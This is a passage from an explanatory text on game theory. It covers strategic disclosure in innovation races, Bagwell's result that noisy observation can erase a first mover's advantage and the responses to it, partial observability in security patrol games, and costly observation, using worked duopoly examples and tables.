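*Strategic Information Revelation* (1990), by Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, Andrew Postlewaite and Kotaro Suzumura, applies the argument to competing firms and gives conditions under which it holds. In a duopoly like the chip market, for instance, a firm with unusually low costs wants its rival to know, because the rival will then produce less. A firm with average costs has to prove them too, or the rival will assume its costs are high.

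The argument depends on the rival knowing that the firm could prove its progress if it wanted to. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the firm can't, perhaps because its results are too preliminary to demonstrate. A firm with two or more steps still proves them if it can, but a firm with one step or none now stays silent. The rival can't tell whether a silent firm has made little progress or is unable to prove its progress, so it estimates that the firm has completed about 1.6 steps on average. Ronald Dye made this point in 1985 about managers who may or may not have information to give investors.

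Unravelling can also stop because proof is expensive or reveals too much. A firm that reveals its solution to prove it has solved a problem, hoping to make its rival quit, may instead help the rival catch up.

The most serious failure occurs when firms prefer to appear behind because news of a lead would make the rival speed up or switch to a better plan. A firm can prove it has completed four steps by producing the results, but it can hardly prove it has completed only one, because it might be withholding other results. A rival therefore has little reason to believe modest claims, and it can't treat a firm's failure to prove it is behind as a sign that it is ahead.

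### Hiding a breakthrough

A firm that intends to reveal its invention must still decide when. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study patent races in which each firm's progress is secret and grows by random jumps. They give a strategic reason for the saying that big things happen fast, and they find that stronger patent rights need not lead firms to disclose more. A stronger patent increases the value of filing first, but it may also increase the value of having a better invention to file.

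Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, examine a breakthrough that comes partway through a race. Two firms want to develop a product such as a vaccine. They can use an old technology, or first search for a new one that would make development faster. Suppose development takes 10 years on average with the old technology, while finding the new one takes 5 and developing the product with it takes another 2. Both firms start by searching, because that route takes 7 years on average instead of 10.

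Firm A then finds the new technology. If firm B knows this, it should stop searching and develop the product the old way, which gives it a one-in-six chance of beating A. If it keeps searching, its chance is only one in seven, because it has to find the technology and then finish first. B keeps searching if A hides its discovery.

B can suspect this, but in this example it never becomes suspicious enough to switch. A firm with the new technology would probably finish soon, so every month without a product from A is evidence that A hasn't found it. B's estimate of the chance that A has the technology never goes above 40%.

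A could instead patent the technology and license it to B. This would be best for the two firms together, since both could then use the faster method. But applying for the patent reveals A's progress to B. B can then make the right choice if it turns down the licence, so A has to offer B better terms.

The outcome depends on the size of the prize and on prior-use rights, which let a firm that made the same discovery in secret keep using it after another firm patents it. If a prior-use claim succeeds at most 75% of the time, the firms in this example always patent and license in equilibrium. If it always succeeds, they do so only when the prize is less than 5.8 times the expected cost of developing the product the old way. Kim and Poggi show that firms hide every discovery when the prize is large enough and the protection strong enough. Between these extremes, firms would probably reveal some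 discoveries and hide others.

In this example, nearly all the delay from secrecy comes from B not having the new technology, and B's wasted searching adds only about two and a half weeks. The product arrives after 3.5 years on average if the firms share the technology, 4.17 years if they can see each other's breakthroughs but don't share them, and 4.21 years if the breakthroughs are also secret.

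Firm A gains from hiding its breakthrough only because firm B would make a better decision if it knew. If the new technology were so easy to find that B should keep searching even if A already had it, B would keep searching whether it knew or not. Kim and Poggi find that in this case firms have no reason to hide a discovery and always patent it.

*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that each receive some private evidence about whether a risky project is worthwhile and compete to invest first. If the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, competition eliminates all the profit, and total welfare doesn't depend on how much of the evidence is public. If some firms' evidence is more public than others', welfare is highest when this difference is largest. A rule that makes all firms disclose more can then do harm, especially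 when competition is severe.

### When the United States published applications sooner

The United States used to keep a patent application secret until it granted the patent. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 introduced publication 18 months after filing for most applications filed from 29 November 2000. This made most American patents public about two years sooner. In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu separated the law's effects from other changes by comparing American patents with their European "twins", which cover the same inventions but were not subject to the law.

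After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between patents on more distantly related inventions. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. These results suggest that fewer firms were unknowingly repeating each other's work. Research spending also rose, and among publicly listed companies it rose more at those whose patents had typically taken longer to be granted and had therefore stayed secret longer. A delay one standard deviation longer was associated with a 4% increase in spending.

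This counts against the idea that seeing a rival's progress mainly makes firms give up. But a published application explains how an invention works as well as showing how far its owner has got, so some of the extra research may come from useful knowledge rather than from a clearer view of the race. Publication 18 months after filing may also come too late to affect who wins. And because the firms that had to publish had already filed a claim to their inventions, the study is weak evidence about what would happen if firms had to reveal unprotected work during a race.

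## A little noise and the leader's advantage, 1995 to 1999

In the patent-race models, a firm might learn of its rival's progress late or not at all, but whatever it learned was true. Real reports about rivals are sometimes false. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in such reports eliminates the first mover's entire advantage.

The claim mattered beyond Stackelberg's duopoly. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, list other models that depend on visible commitment. In some, firms overinvest in cutting costs or governments subsidise exporters in order to change what a rival does later. If Bagwell was right, these moves would fail unless the rival could see them perfectly.

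### Why the follower ignores the report

In Bagwell's example, each firm in the duopoly chooses between two outputs. C is the firm's output in Cournot's market and S is its output in Stackelberg's, so S is large for the leader (the firm that moves first) and small for the follower. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
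| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more by playing C than S, whatever the follower does, and the follower always does best by matching the leader. If they choose at the same time, both play C and each earn 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader can play S, count on the follower to match it, and earn 5, so the first-mover advantage is 1.

Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 5% of the time. The leader can't always play S in equilibrium, because the follower would expect S, treat any report of C as an error, and play S regardless. The leader could then switch to C and earn 6 instead of 5. Always playing C is an equilibrium, because the follower dismisses any report of S and plays C, so switching to S would earn the leader only 3 instead of 4. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and it gives the leader the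 same payoff as if both had moved at once. The argument would be the same if the report were wrong once in a million times.

Bagwell's general theorem rests on the same reasoning. In a pure-strategy equilibrium the leader takes one definite action, and the follower is certain of it in advance. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, cannot shift a belief that is already certain. If x is the probability that the follower gives to S before the report arrives, then

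probability of S after a report of C = 0.05x / (0.05x + 0.95(1 − x))

When x is 1, the result is also 1. The follower therefore makes the same reply to every report, and the leader picks its best response to that fixed reply. Each side then acts as it would in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

The theorem requires that the follower have a single best response to each of the leader's actions and that every report be possible after every action. The second condition would fail in the chip market if reports of firm 1's output were never off by more than half a million chips. Firm 2 could then conclude from a report of 4.5 million that firm 1 had not made 6 million, and act on that.

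Noise also hurts a first mover that gains by restraint. Suppose the internet provider's customer relies on a review that is wrong 5% of the time. If she were certain of high quality, she would dismiss a bad review as a mistake and buy anyway, so the provider would cut its quality. In pure strategies they end up with low quality and no sale, although both would prefer a sale at high quality.

### The equilibria in which the leader is less predictable

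The follower has a reason to use the report if the leader sometimes plays S and sometimes C. Because the follower gains 1 by matching either choice, it plays S whenever it thinks S is more likely than C. By the formula above, the two are equally likely after a report of C when x is 0.95, and after a report of S when x is 0.05.

Let a be the chance that the follower plays S after a report of S, and b the chance that it plays S after a report of C. Then

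leader's payoff from S = 3 + 2 × (0.95a + 0.05b)

leader's payoff from C = 4 + 2 × (0.05a + 0.95b)

The leader is willing to mix only if these are equal, which requires a − b = 5/9. If x were between 0.05 and 0.95, the follower would always act on the report, making a − b equal to 1, and the leader would strictly prefer S. If x were outside that range, the follower would ignore the report and the leader would strictly prefer C. That leaves two possibilities:

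- The leader plays S with a probability of 0.95. The follower plays S after every report of S and with a probability of 4/9 after a report of C. The leader earns about 4.94.
- The leader plays S with a probability of 0.05. The follower plays C after every report of C and plays S with a probability of 5/9 after a report of S. The leader earns about 4.06.

Economists call these the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium and the noisy Cournot equilibrium. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader plays C instead of S exactly as often as the report is wrong, so a report of C is as likely to be true as false. The follower acts on a report of C a little more than half the time, which removes the leader's gain from playing C.

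Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's game at different levels of report accuracy and found that the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium exists only when the report is right at least 75% of the time. The payoffs in the next table follow from the equations above.

| How often the report is wrong | Follower's chance of playing S after a report of C, noisy Stackelberg | Leader's payoff, noisy Stackelberg | Leader's payoff, noisy Cournot | Leader's payoff, pure equilibrium |
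|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 4.99 | 4.01 | 4 |
| 5% | 44% | 4.94 | 4.06 | 4 |
| 10% | 38% | 4.88 | 4.13 | 4 |
| 20% | 17% | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4 |
| 25% | 0% | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4 |

In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, a small error rate reduces the leader's advantage only slightly, as one would expect. But the advantage does not shrink gradually to zero as errors become more frequent. When the report is wrong 25% of the time, the follower already acts on every report, so it can't react any more strongly. When the report is wrong 30% of the time, the leader has no advantage in any equilibrium.

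### Which equilibrium should players expect?

Bagwell also worked out the mixed equilibria, but based his conclusion on the pure one. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that the conclusion depends entirely on the restriction to pure equilibria, which they called "not compelling". They showed that such games always have a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reached a similar result for any number of leaders and followers, although it can fail for special combinations of payoffs.

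An equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome therefore exists, but the players may not end up in it. The leader prefers this equilibrium to the pure one, while the follower prefers the reverse. With 5% noise, the follower earns 4 in the pure equilibrium and only 2.05 in the noisy Stackelberg one, so the players can't select an equilibrium by choosing the one they both like best.

The pure equilibrium has the advantage of being strict, meaning that each player would lose by departing from it alone. In a mixed equilibrium, the leader gets the same payoff from S and C, so it has no incentive to choose S exactly 95% of the time. But the follower would lose very little by departing from the pure equilibrium. A false report of S arrives 5% of the time, and acting on it lowers the follower's payoff by 1, so the average loss is 0.05. With 1% noise, it is 0.01.

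To choose between the equilibria, van Damme and Hurkens combined parts of Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection with parts of a theory Harsanyi published in 1995. Their combined theory selects the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, report that van Damme and Hurkens also gave several arguments that perfectly rational players would see this equilibrium as the natural one to expect.

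One of the main tools in Harsanyi and Selten's theory is the tracing procedure, a model of how players might reason from vague expectations to an equilibrium. Each player starts with a guess about what the other will do and finds its best response. It then gives steadily less weight to the guess and more to what the other player would actually do, until the guess has no weight.

A run of this procedure in Bagwell's game shows why it can favour the leader. Suppose the follower initially thinks S and C equally likely, and the leader expects the follower to ignore the report. The follower then trusts the report, because it has no strong opinion, while the leader plays C. Once the weight on actual behaviour passes 5/9, the leader switches to S, because it now gives enough weight to the follower's trust in the report. Above 90%, the follower is so confident of S that it begins to dismiss some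 reports of C, and the leader occasionally plays C. When the initial guesses have no weight left, the players have reached the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium.

If the leader starts with the same guess, the players arrive there as long as the follower initially believes the chance of S is more than about 11%. If the report is wrong only 1% of the time, a chance of about 2% is enough. The players reach the pure equilibrium only if the follower starts out nearly sure that the leader will play C.

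This argument for the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium is reasonable, but it assumes that both players reason in the same elaborate way and know where the other's reasoning starts. Players who learn from experience may reach a different outcome. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied populations of leaders and followers who meet repeatedly and gradually adopt strategies that earn high payoffs. Their game had different payoffs but the same structure.

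They first looked at models in which successful strategies spread smoothly through very large populations. Populations that start near the pure equilibrium settle into it, however small the noise is. In the replicator dynamic, the standard model of this kind, populations that start near the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium can circle around it without ever settling. When almost all leaders play S, followers stop paying attention to reports of C, so more leaders play C, which makes the reports worth attention again. In a slightly different version of the model, populations do settle into the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium.

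Oechssler and Schlag then looked at finite populations whose members occasionally try a strategy at random. If these experiments are rare, then in the long run the populations spend almost all their time in the pure equilibrium, provided each population has more members than 1 divided by the error rate. That means more than 20 members at a 5% error rate and more than 100 at 1%. The method gives no general answer for smaller populations.

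Only one of Oechssler and Schlag's models clearly favours the leader. In it, a few players at a time switch to the best response to the other population's exact current behaviour. As the noise shrinks, almost every starting point leads to the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. They consider it somewhat unrealistic that players would know the other population's behaviour so precisely.

These results count against any general claim that the leader keeps its advantage. They are less informative about a single race between two firms or governments, which have no long series of similar races to learn from. In the laboratory, Huck and Müller found that people who played a similar game several times mostly came close to the Stackelberg outcome.

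### A follower that isn't sure what the leader will do

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, the follower treats any unexpected report as an error, even if reports are almost never wrong. Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, thinks this is unreasonable. If a worker's output matches his effort 9,999 times in 10,000, an employer who sees low output should suspect low effort rather than chance. Kim proposes that players may abandon an expectation when they see something that would be very unlikely if the expectation were correct. Under this rule, Bagwell's leader can play S while the follower acts on every report. The leader then earns 4.9 from S and would earn only 4.1 from C, so it has no reason to switch.

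But Kim's rule also allows the outcome in which both play C, so it makes the leader's advantage possible without making it likely. The rule also works in this game only if "very unlikely" includes events as common as the report's errors. Otherwise the follower has to dismiss the report, as before.

The follower can also have good reasons for doubt without any change to Bayes' rule. Oechssler and Schlag mention work by Adolph from 1996 showing that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their choices. Suppose a leader that intends one action takes the other by mistake 10% of the time, and the report is still wrong 5% of the time. If the follower expects the leader to intend S, a report of C is true with a probability of

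(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 68%

so the follower plays C. By the same calculation, a follower that expects the leader to intend C should play S after a report of S. The follower acts on the report in both cases, and the leader therefore does better by intending S. With these numbers, the only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one in which the leader keeps most of its advantage. The mistakes cost the leader something, since it earns 4.82 on average instead of 4.9, but they make its choice worth watching.

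Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, found a more common reason for the follower to be in doubt. A leader often knows things that the follower does not, such as its own costs. The follower may know exactly how a low-cost leader and a high-cost leader would each behave, but not which one it faces. It can then learn something from a report of the leader's output, even if every type of leader uses a pure strategy.

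The chip market shows how much this matters. Suppose firm 2 doesn't know firm 1's cost per chip, which follows a bell curve around the zero cost assumed earlier. (Zero here stands for the average cost, so that the figures stay comparable.) The errors in the report of firm 1's output also follow a bell curve around zero. Firm 2 starts from the output m that it expects on average and moves a fraction k of the way towards the reported figure. Its average output is therefore

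q2 = 6 − (m + k(q1 − m))/2

An extra unit from firm 1 makes firm 2 cut its output by k/2 on average, compared with 1/2 when it sees firm 1's output perfectly. If firm 1 maximises its profit given this reaction and firm 2's expectation is right on average, firm 1's average output is

m = 12 / (3 − k)

The fraction k depends on the ratio of the standard deviation of firm 1's cost to the standard deviation of the report's error. The first column of the table gives this ratio.

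| Spread of costs relative to the report's errors | Weight firm 2 gives the report (k) | Firm 1's average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 4.29 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 4.8 |
| 3.3 | 90% | 5.71 |
| No errors in the report | 100% | 6 |

For a given spread of costs, firm 1's output approaches the Stackelberg level of 6 as the report becomes more accurate. It falls towards the Cournot level of 4 if the report's accuracy stays the same while firm 2 becomes surer of firm 1's costs. Bagwell's result is the extreme case in which firm 2 is certain of firm 1's costs and so ignores even a very accurate report.

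Maggi's own result is more general. When the noise is small, every equilibrium is close to the Stackelberg outcome, except perhaps for a range of leader types that all choose the same action. The follower can learn nothing from these leaders' behaviour, so Bagwell's problem returns for them.

The result requires that the leader's private information matter to the follower only through what the leader does. Firm 1's costs meet this condition, since firm 2's profit depends on firm 1's output, not on its cost of production. In a technology race, the leader may instead know whether an approach works, which the follower would like to know for its own research. The leader then has to consider both how its investment will affect the rival's efforts and what it will reveal about the approach. It might invest less to hide that the approach is promising. According to Kim, the first-mover advantage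 may or may not appear in such cases.

### How much doubt is enough

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that Bagwell's result is itself fragile, because a follower can hardly ever be certain of a leader's rationality, preferences and beliefs without observing the leader's actions. A follower with doubts has a reason to observe those actions, which gives the leader a reason to influence what the follower sees. This is a strong objection to applying the pure-strategy result to real rivals.

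Yet when the report is noisy, a slight doubt about the leader's move may not be enough to make the follower act on the report. Suppose Bagwell's follower thinks there is a 1% chance that the leader has played C instead of S, and then gets a report of C from a source that is wrong 5% of the time. The chance that the leader played C is then only 16%, so the follower should still play S. In this game, a report of C should change the follower's action only if the follower's initial doubt is greater than the report's error rate. More accurate observation therefore helps the leader because the follower sees the move correctly more often and needs less initial doubt to act on what it sees.

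Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also say that the leader's advantage returns in mixed equilibria because the report is valuable to the follower. This does not hold in Bagwell's game. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium with 5% noise, the follower earns 2.05 on average, the same as it would earn by ignoring the report and always playing S. The leader only needs the follower to act on the report often enough, whether or not the follower gains by it.

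Some real followers have been nearly as certain of the leader's move as the follower in Bagwell's model. The US Air Force explained away the lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force, so Soviet restraint had little chance of influencing it. The British Admiralty was less certain about Germany in 1908, and a few reports of early shipbuilding orders changed its mind.

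## When the follower sees the move only some of the time

In Bagwell's example, a follower that is certain the leader played S can dismiss a noisy report of C as a mistake. A follower that either sees the leader's move correctly or knows that it has seen nothing cannot do this. If it sees C, it knows the leader played C, so it plays C in reply. The leader can therefore expect a response whenever the follower sees its move, however sure the follower was beforehand.

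Bhaskar Chakravorti and Yossi Spiegel studied such followers in a 1993 working paper on commitment under imperfect observability. They argued that a leader is better off when followers know they have missed its move than when they misread it without realising.

The observation probability, p, depends partly on timing. If news of a move leaks out at a steady rate, for instance, p is higher the longer the follower can wait before committing.

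### The chip market at any value of p

The calculations in this part and the next two are worked illustrations. As before, two firms with no costs sell at

price = a − q1 − q2

A follower that sees q1 makes (a − q1)/2. A follower that sees nothing makes (a − m)/2, where m is the output it expects from the leader. The leader's average profit is

q1 × (a − q1 − p(a − q1)/2 − (1 − p)(a − m)/2)

An extra unit from the leader makes the follower cut its output by half a unit, but only if the follower sees it, so the average cut is p/2. The leader takes m as given, because it can't change what an uninformed follower expects. Its profit is largest when

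a − 2q1 − p(a − 2q1)/2 − (1 − p)(a − m)/2 = 0

In equilibrium the follower's expectation is right, so m equals q1, and the equation gives

leader's output = a/(3 − p)

leader's profit = a²(2 − p)/(2(3 − p)²)

The follower produces a(2 − p)/(2(3 − p)) units. The price is the same number, so the follower's profit is the square of its output. The table uses a = 12.

| Chance that the follower sees the move (p) | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
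|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 4.36 | 3.82 | 16.66 | 14.58 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 12.96 |
| 0.75 | 5.33 | 3.33 | 17.78 | 11.11 |
| 0.9 | 5.71 | 3.14 | 17.96 | 9.88 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

At p = 0.5 the leader has no reason to make anything other than 4.8. If it made 6, the follower would cut back to 3 half the time and make 3.6 otherwise, and the leader would earn 16.2 on average. If it made 4, it would earn 16.8.

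The output formula is the same as the one for a follower that is unsure of the leader's costs and gives a noisy report a weight of k, except that p replaces k. A follower that reacts fully half the time has the same average effect on the leader as one that always reacts halfway. But here the leader keeps part of its advantage even when the follower knows the leader's costs exactly.

The leader's profit rises quickly at first as p increases, then levels off. At p = 0.5, the leader already has 1.28 of the 2 it could gain from full visibility. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.04 to the leader's profit and takes 0.88 from the follower's. *Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002) found that in laboratory markets of this kind the leader's advantage grew with p, although leaders did not exploit it fully.

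### What a follower gains if the leader knows it won't look

In any row of the table, the follower earns the same amount whether or not it sees the move. At p = 0.5, it correctly expects the leader to produce 4.8, so it produces 3.6 either way. Yet it earns 16 if the leader knows that it never looks and only 9 if the leader knows that it always does. The loss comes entirely from the leader producing more when it thinks the follower may be looking.

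A follower that secretly stops looking therefore gains nothing. If the leader still believes that p is 1, it makes 6, and the follower's best response is to make 3 and earn 9. To earn 16, the follower has to convince the leader that it can't look.

A promise not to look is hard to believe, so the follower would do better to make looking pointless, for instance by signing a contract for 4 million chips before it could learn anything about the leader's output. The firms would then be back in Cournot's market.

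The follower gains 7 when it cannot see the leader's output, while the leader loses only 2. The follower could therefore pay the leader 3 to keep its output secret, and both firms would earn more. Their customers would be worse off, because the price would rise from 3 to 4.

### A threshold at one half

Bagwell's example gives a sharper result because the leader has only two choices. The payoffs are the same as before, so a follower that sees the move does best by matching it.

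Suppose the follower expects S and plays S when it sees nothing. The leader earns 5 from S. If it switches to C, the follower sees this with probability p and plays C, which leaves the leader with 4. Otherwise the follower plays S and the leader gets 6. The leader keeps to S if

5 ≥ 4p + 6(1 − p)

which holds exactly when p is at least one half. A follower that expects C plays C when it sees nothing, so the leader earns 4 from C and 5p + 3(1 − p) from S. It keeps to C exactly when p is at most one half.

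There are no other equilibria, except when the chance that the follower sees the move is exactly one half. Whatever an uninformed follower does, the leader gains 1 by playing S if the follower sees the move and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the leader plays S when the follower is more likely than not to see it. With a noisy report that was wrong 5% of the time, the same game had three equilibria, and theorists disagreed about which one to expect. If the follower instead misses the move 5% of the time and knows when it has missed it, the only equilibrium is the one in which the leader plays S and earns 5.

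The threshold depends on the payoffs. If playing S unseen reduced the leader's payoff by 3 instead of 1, p would have to be at least three quarters. With the original payoffs, the follower earns 4 when p is 0.49 but only 2 when it is 0.51. The chip market has no such jump because the leader can adjust its output by any amount.

These results also assume that the follower is equally likely to see either move. A large factory may be easier to spot than a small one, in which case seeing nothing is evidence of a small factory. Suppose the follower sees S with probability p but can never see C. The leader can't always play S unless p is 1, because the follower couldn't tell a switch to C from an S it had missed. If p is above one half, the leader mixes S and C and earns 6 − 1/p, or about 4.67 when p is 0.75. The leader still gains from being seen, but less than it would if the follower could also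 see C.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly sharp threshold in a different setting. Two computer programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each program gets partial information about which of eight programs it is facing, and cooperates if it gives enough weight to opponents with which it would cooperate. The researchers call the required weight "caution". They measure transparency, which differs from p, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it.

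That figure is close to one half only by coincidence. The threshold is 0.14 at a caution of 0.5, and the programs need full transparency at a caution of 1. Whether there is a single threshold also depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold. A theorem in the same paper is closer to the leader's problem. If each player can change how its program behaves without changing what the other learns, the pure-strategy outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, no matter how much else each learns about the other.

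### Patrols that an attacker may or may not have watched

The value of p matters in practice to security agencies. Los Angeles International Airport has used game theory to place checkpoints and dog teams, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used it to assign officers to flights. The defender is the leader in these games and commits to probabilities, such as a 30% chance of guarding a given terminal, assuming that an attacker can watch for weeks, learn the probabilities and then choose a target. But the defender usually can't tell whether anyone has been watching.

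Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, model this uncertainty. With probability p, the attacker learns how likely the defender is to guard each target, but not where the guards are on a particular day. Otherwise the attacker learns nothing. The defender never finds out whether the attacker learned the probabilities.

Being able to show probabilities makes commitment easier. If Bagwell's leader could commit to playing S just over half the time, a follower that knew this would play S, and the leader would earn about 5.5. It would be tempted to play C all the time instead, but that would pay only if p were below one quarter. (This figure is another worked illustration, not a result from the paper.)

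In some games the defender doesn't need to know p. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that if the best strategy to commit to openly is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't see it, then it is an equilibrium strategy at every p, because no other strategy would do better whether or not the attacker has watched.

The software vendor that inspects its customers is close to such a case, because an inspection rate of one in ten is the equilibrium rate and very nearly the best rate to announce. At any p there is an equilibrium in which the vendor inspects at this rate and only uninformed customers cheat. When p is one half, the vendor loses 1.05 on average. The vendor can choose its inspection rate without knowing p, but it would still prefer a high p.

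The proof covers many patrol problems in which an attacker can hit only one target. The researchers also generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. The best open strategy failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of games when the attacker could hit only one target and patrols covered two or three places. It failed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once. The leader's best open strategy also isn't an equilibrium strategy in the chip market, where making 6 is the leader's best choice if the follower sees it but a poor choice if the follower doesn't.

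Even a small chance that the follower hasn't seen the leader's strategy can change what that strategy should be. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the leader can choose up or down. If it openly favours either one eight times in nine, the follower's reply gives the leader about 9.11. But suppose p, the chance that the follower sees the strategy, is 0.99, and the leader always favours up. A follower that sees nothing also prepares for up, so the leader could do slightly better by favouring down instead, and the follower can foresee this. In the only equilibrium, the leader first tosses a coin to decide which option to favour, and a follower that sees nothing has to plan for both.

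The leader then earns about 9.03, so a 1% chance that its move is not seen changes its plan but lowers its payoff by less than 0.1. Such double randomising was very rare when Korzhyk and colleagues solved random games with 15 actions on each side. The leader's payoff generally rose with p, as in the chip market. In many standard types of game the same strategy worked over a wide range of p, but in games with entirely random payoffs it often did not.

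An attacker's knowledge may also be partial in other ways. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, considers defenders who reveal only some aspects of their actions. An attacker might see which entrances have guards, for example, without knowing which bags they search. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), the follower has to infer the leader's strategy from examples of its behaviour, which can take many observations. A customer who watches the vendor on 20 occasions has a 12% chance of seeing no inspections, even if the true rate is one in ten. The customer may then cheat, so the vendor may have to inspect more often than it would if customers knew the rate.

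### Spying on a move that the leader can still change

The cases so far assume that a follower can rely on the move it sees, but a leader may change its plan after a spy accurately reports it. In *Price leadership, spying, and secret price changes* (Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter, 2023), a spy reports one firm's price to its rival before the rival sets its own, and the first firm may then get a chance to revise its price secretly. Each firm also has private information, so the rival has to work out both what it can infer about the first firm from the reported price and whether that price still holds. Fan and colleagues find equilibria in which firms with different private information sometimes or always show the same price, and some of these equilibria support collusive outcomes.

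A simpler worked illustration from the chip market shows how being able to revise can hurt the leader. Suppose the follower always sees the leader's first output, but there is an even chance that the leader can secretly change it before production starts. The leader shows 5.65 and the follower replies with 3.53. If the leader can revise, it cuts its output to 4.24. On average, the leader earns 16.94, compared with 18 if it could never revise. The follower earns 12.46 on average instead of 9, because it no longer has to limit its own output as if the leader were certain to produce the full amount shown.

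In this example, the follower sees everything the leader shows, but the leader still loses more than half of its advantage. A leader with an irrevocable plan that its rival sees only half the time earns 17.28, which is more than a leader earns with a perfectly visible plan that it can change.

### Who wants a higher p

Korzhyk and colleagues leave open what happens when the players have some control over p. In the chip market, the leader wants p to be as high as possible and the follower wants it to be zero. In price competition, both want it to be high. With the earlier demand for two similar products, the leader earns 64.2 and the follower 65.1 when p is one half, compared with 64 each when p is zero. The leader therefore has no reason to hide its price, and the follower has no reason to avoid seeing it, although their customers would prefer the price to stay hidden.

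The answer changes again if seeing the move lets the follower copy it. Suppose the leader's new factory uses a better method, and the follower has to pay c more per chip unless it sees the factory, in which case it can adopt the method at once and avoid the extra cost. When p is 1, the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9, as before. When p is 0, the leader earns (12 + c)²/9 and the follower earns (12 − 2c)²/9.

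| Follower's saving per chip if it copies (c) | Leader's profit, never seen | Leader's profit, always seen | Follower's profit, never looks | Follower's profit, always looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| 1 | 18.8 | 18 | 11.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 25 | 18 | 4 | 9 |

When the follower has nothing to copy, the leader wants to be seen and the follower prefers not to look. If copying saves the follower 3 per chip, the leader hides its factory and the follower sends spies. Between savings of about 0.73 and 1.5 per chip, both firms prefer secrecy, because the leader would lose more from being copied than it would gain by influencing the follower's output, and the follower would save too little to make up for facing a leader that makes 6.

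The example assumes that one look reveals both how much the leader will produce and how. The leader would rather reveal only the first. If it could prove the size of its factory without letting anyone inside, the follower would cut its own output and still pay the higher production cost. With a saving of 3 per chip, the leader would then make 7.5 and earn 28.1, more than under either complete secrecy or complete openness.

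## Paying to look, and laboratory tests of observation

A follower often has to pay to see the leader's move, for instance by hiring spies, analysts or a satellite company. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Várdy (2004) studied a follower that sees the move perfectly if it pays a fee and otherwise learns nothing. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's summary of the result, the leader has no first-mover advantage in any pure-strategy equilibrium, however small the fee.

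### Why the follower keeps its money

In the chip market, a follower that is sure the leader has made 6 has no reason to pay to look, and a leader that expects no one to look would rather make 4.5. The firms therefore each make 4, just as if the leader's output were hidden. Although the follower never pays the fee, its existence lowers the leader's profit by 2 and raises the follower's from 9 to 16. When looking is free, the follower loses nothing by checking a move it already expects, so the problem doesn't arise.

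Várdy's result concerns pure strategies. In Bagwell's example, where each firm chooses between S and C, the leader can keep its whole advantage in a mixed equilibrium. Suppose looking costs 0.05. The follower gains 1 by matching the leader, so a follower that would otherwise play S is willing to pay if there is at least a 5% chance that the leader has played C. As with occasional observation, the leader is willing to mix only if its chance of being seen is exactly one half. In this equilibrium, the leader plays S 95% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and plays S without looking the other half. The leader earns 5, as it would if looking were free. In another mixed equilibrium, the leader plays S only 5% of the time and earns 4, so its payoff depends on what the players expect of each other.

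The chip market has no mixed equilibrium that could rescue the leader. If the follower looks with probability r and makes q2 when it doesn't look, the leader's average profit is

q1 × (12 − q1 − r(6 − q1/2) − (1 − r)q2)

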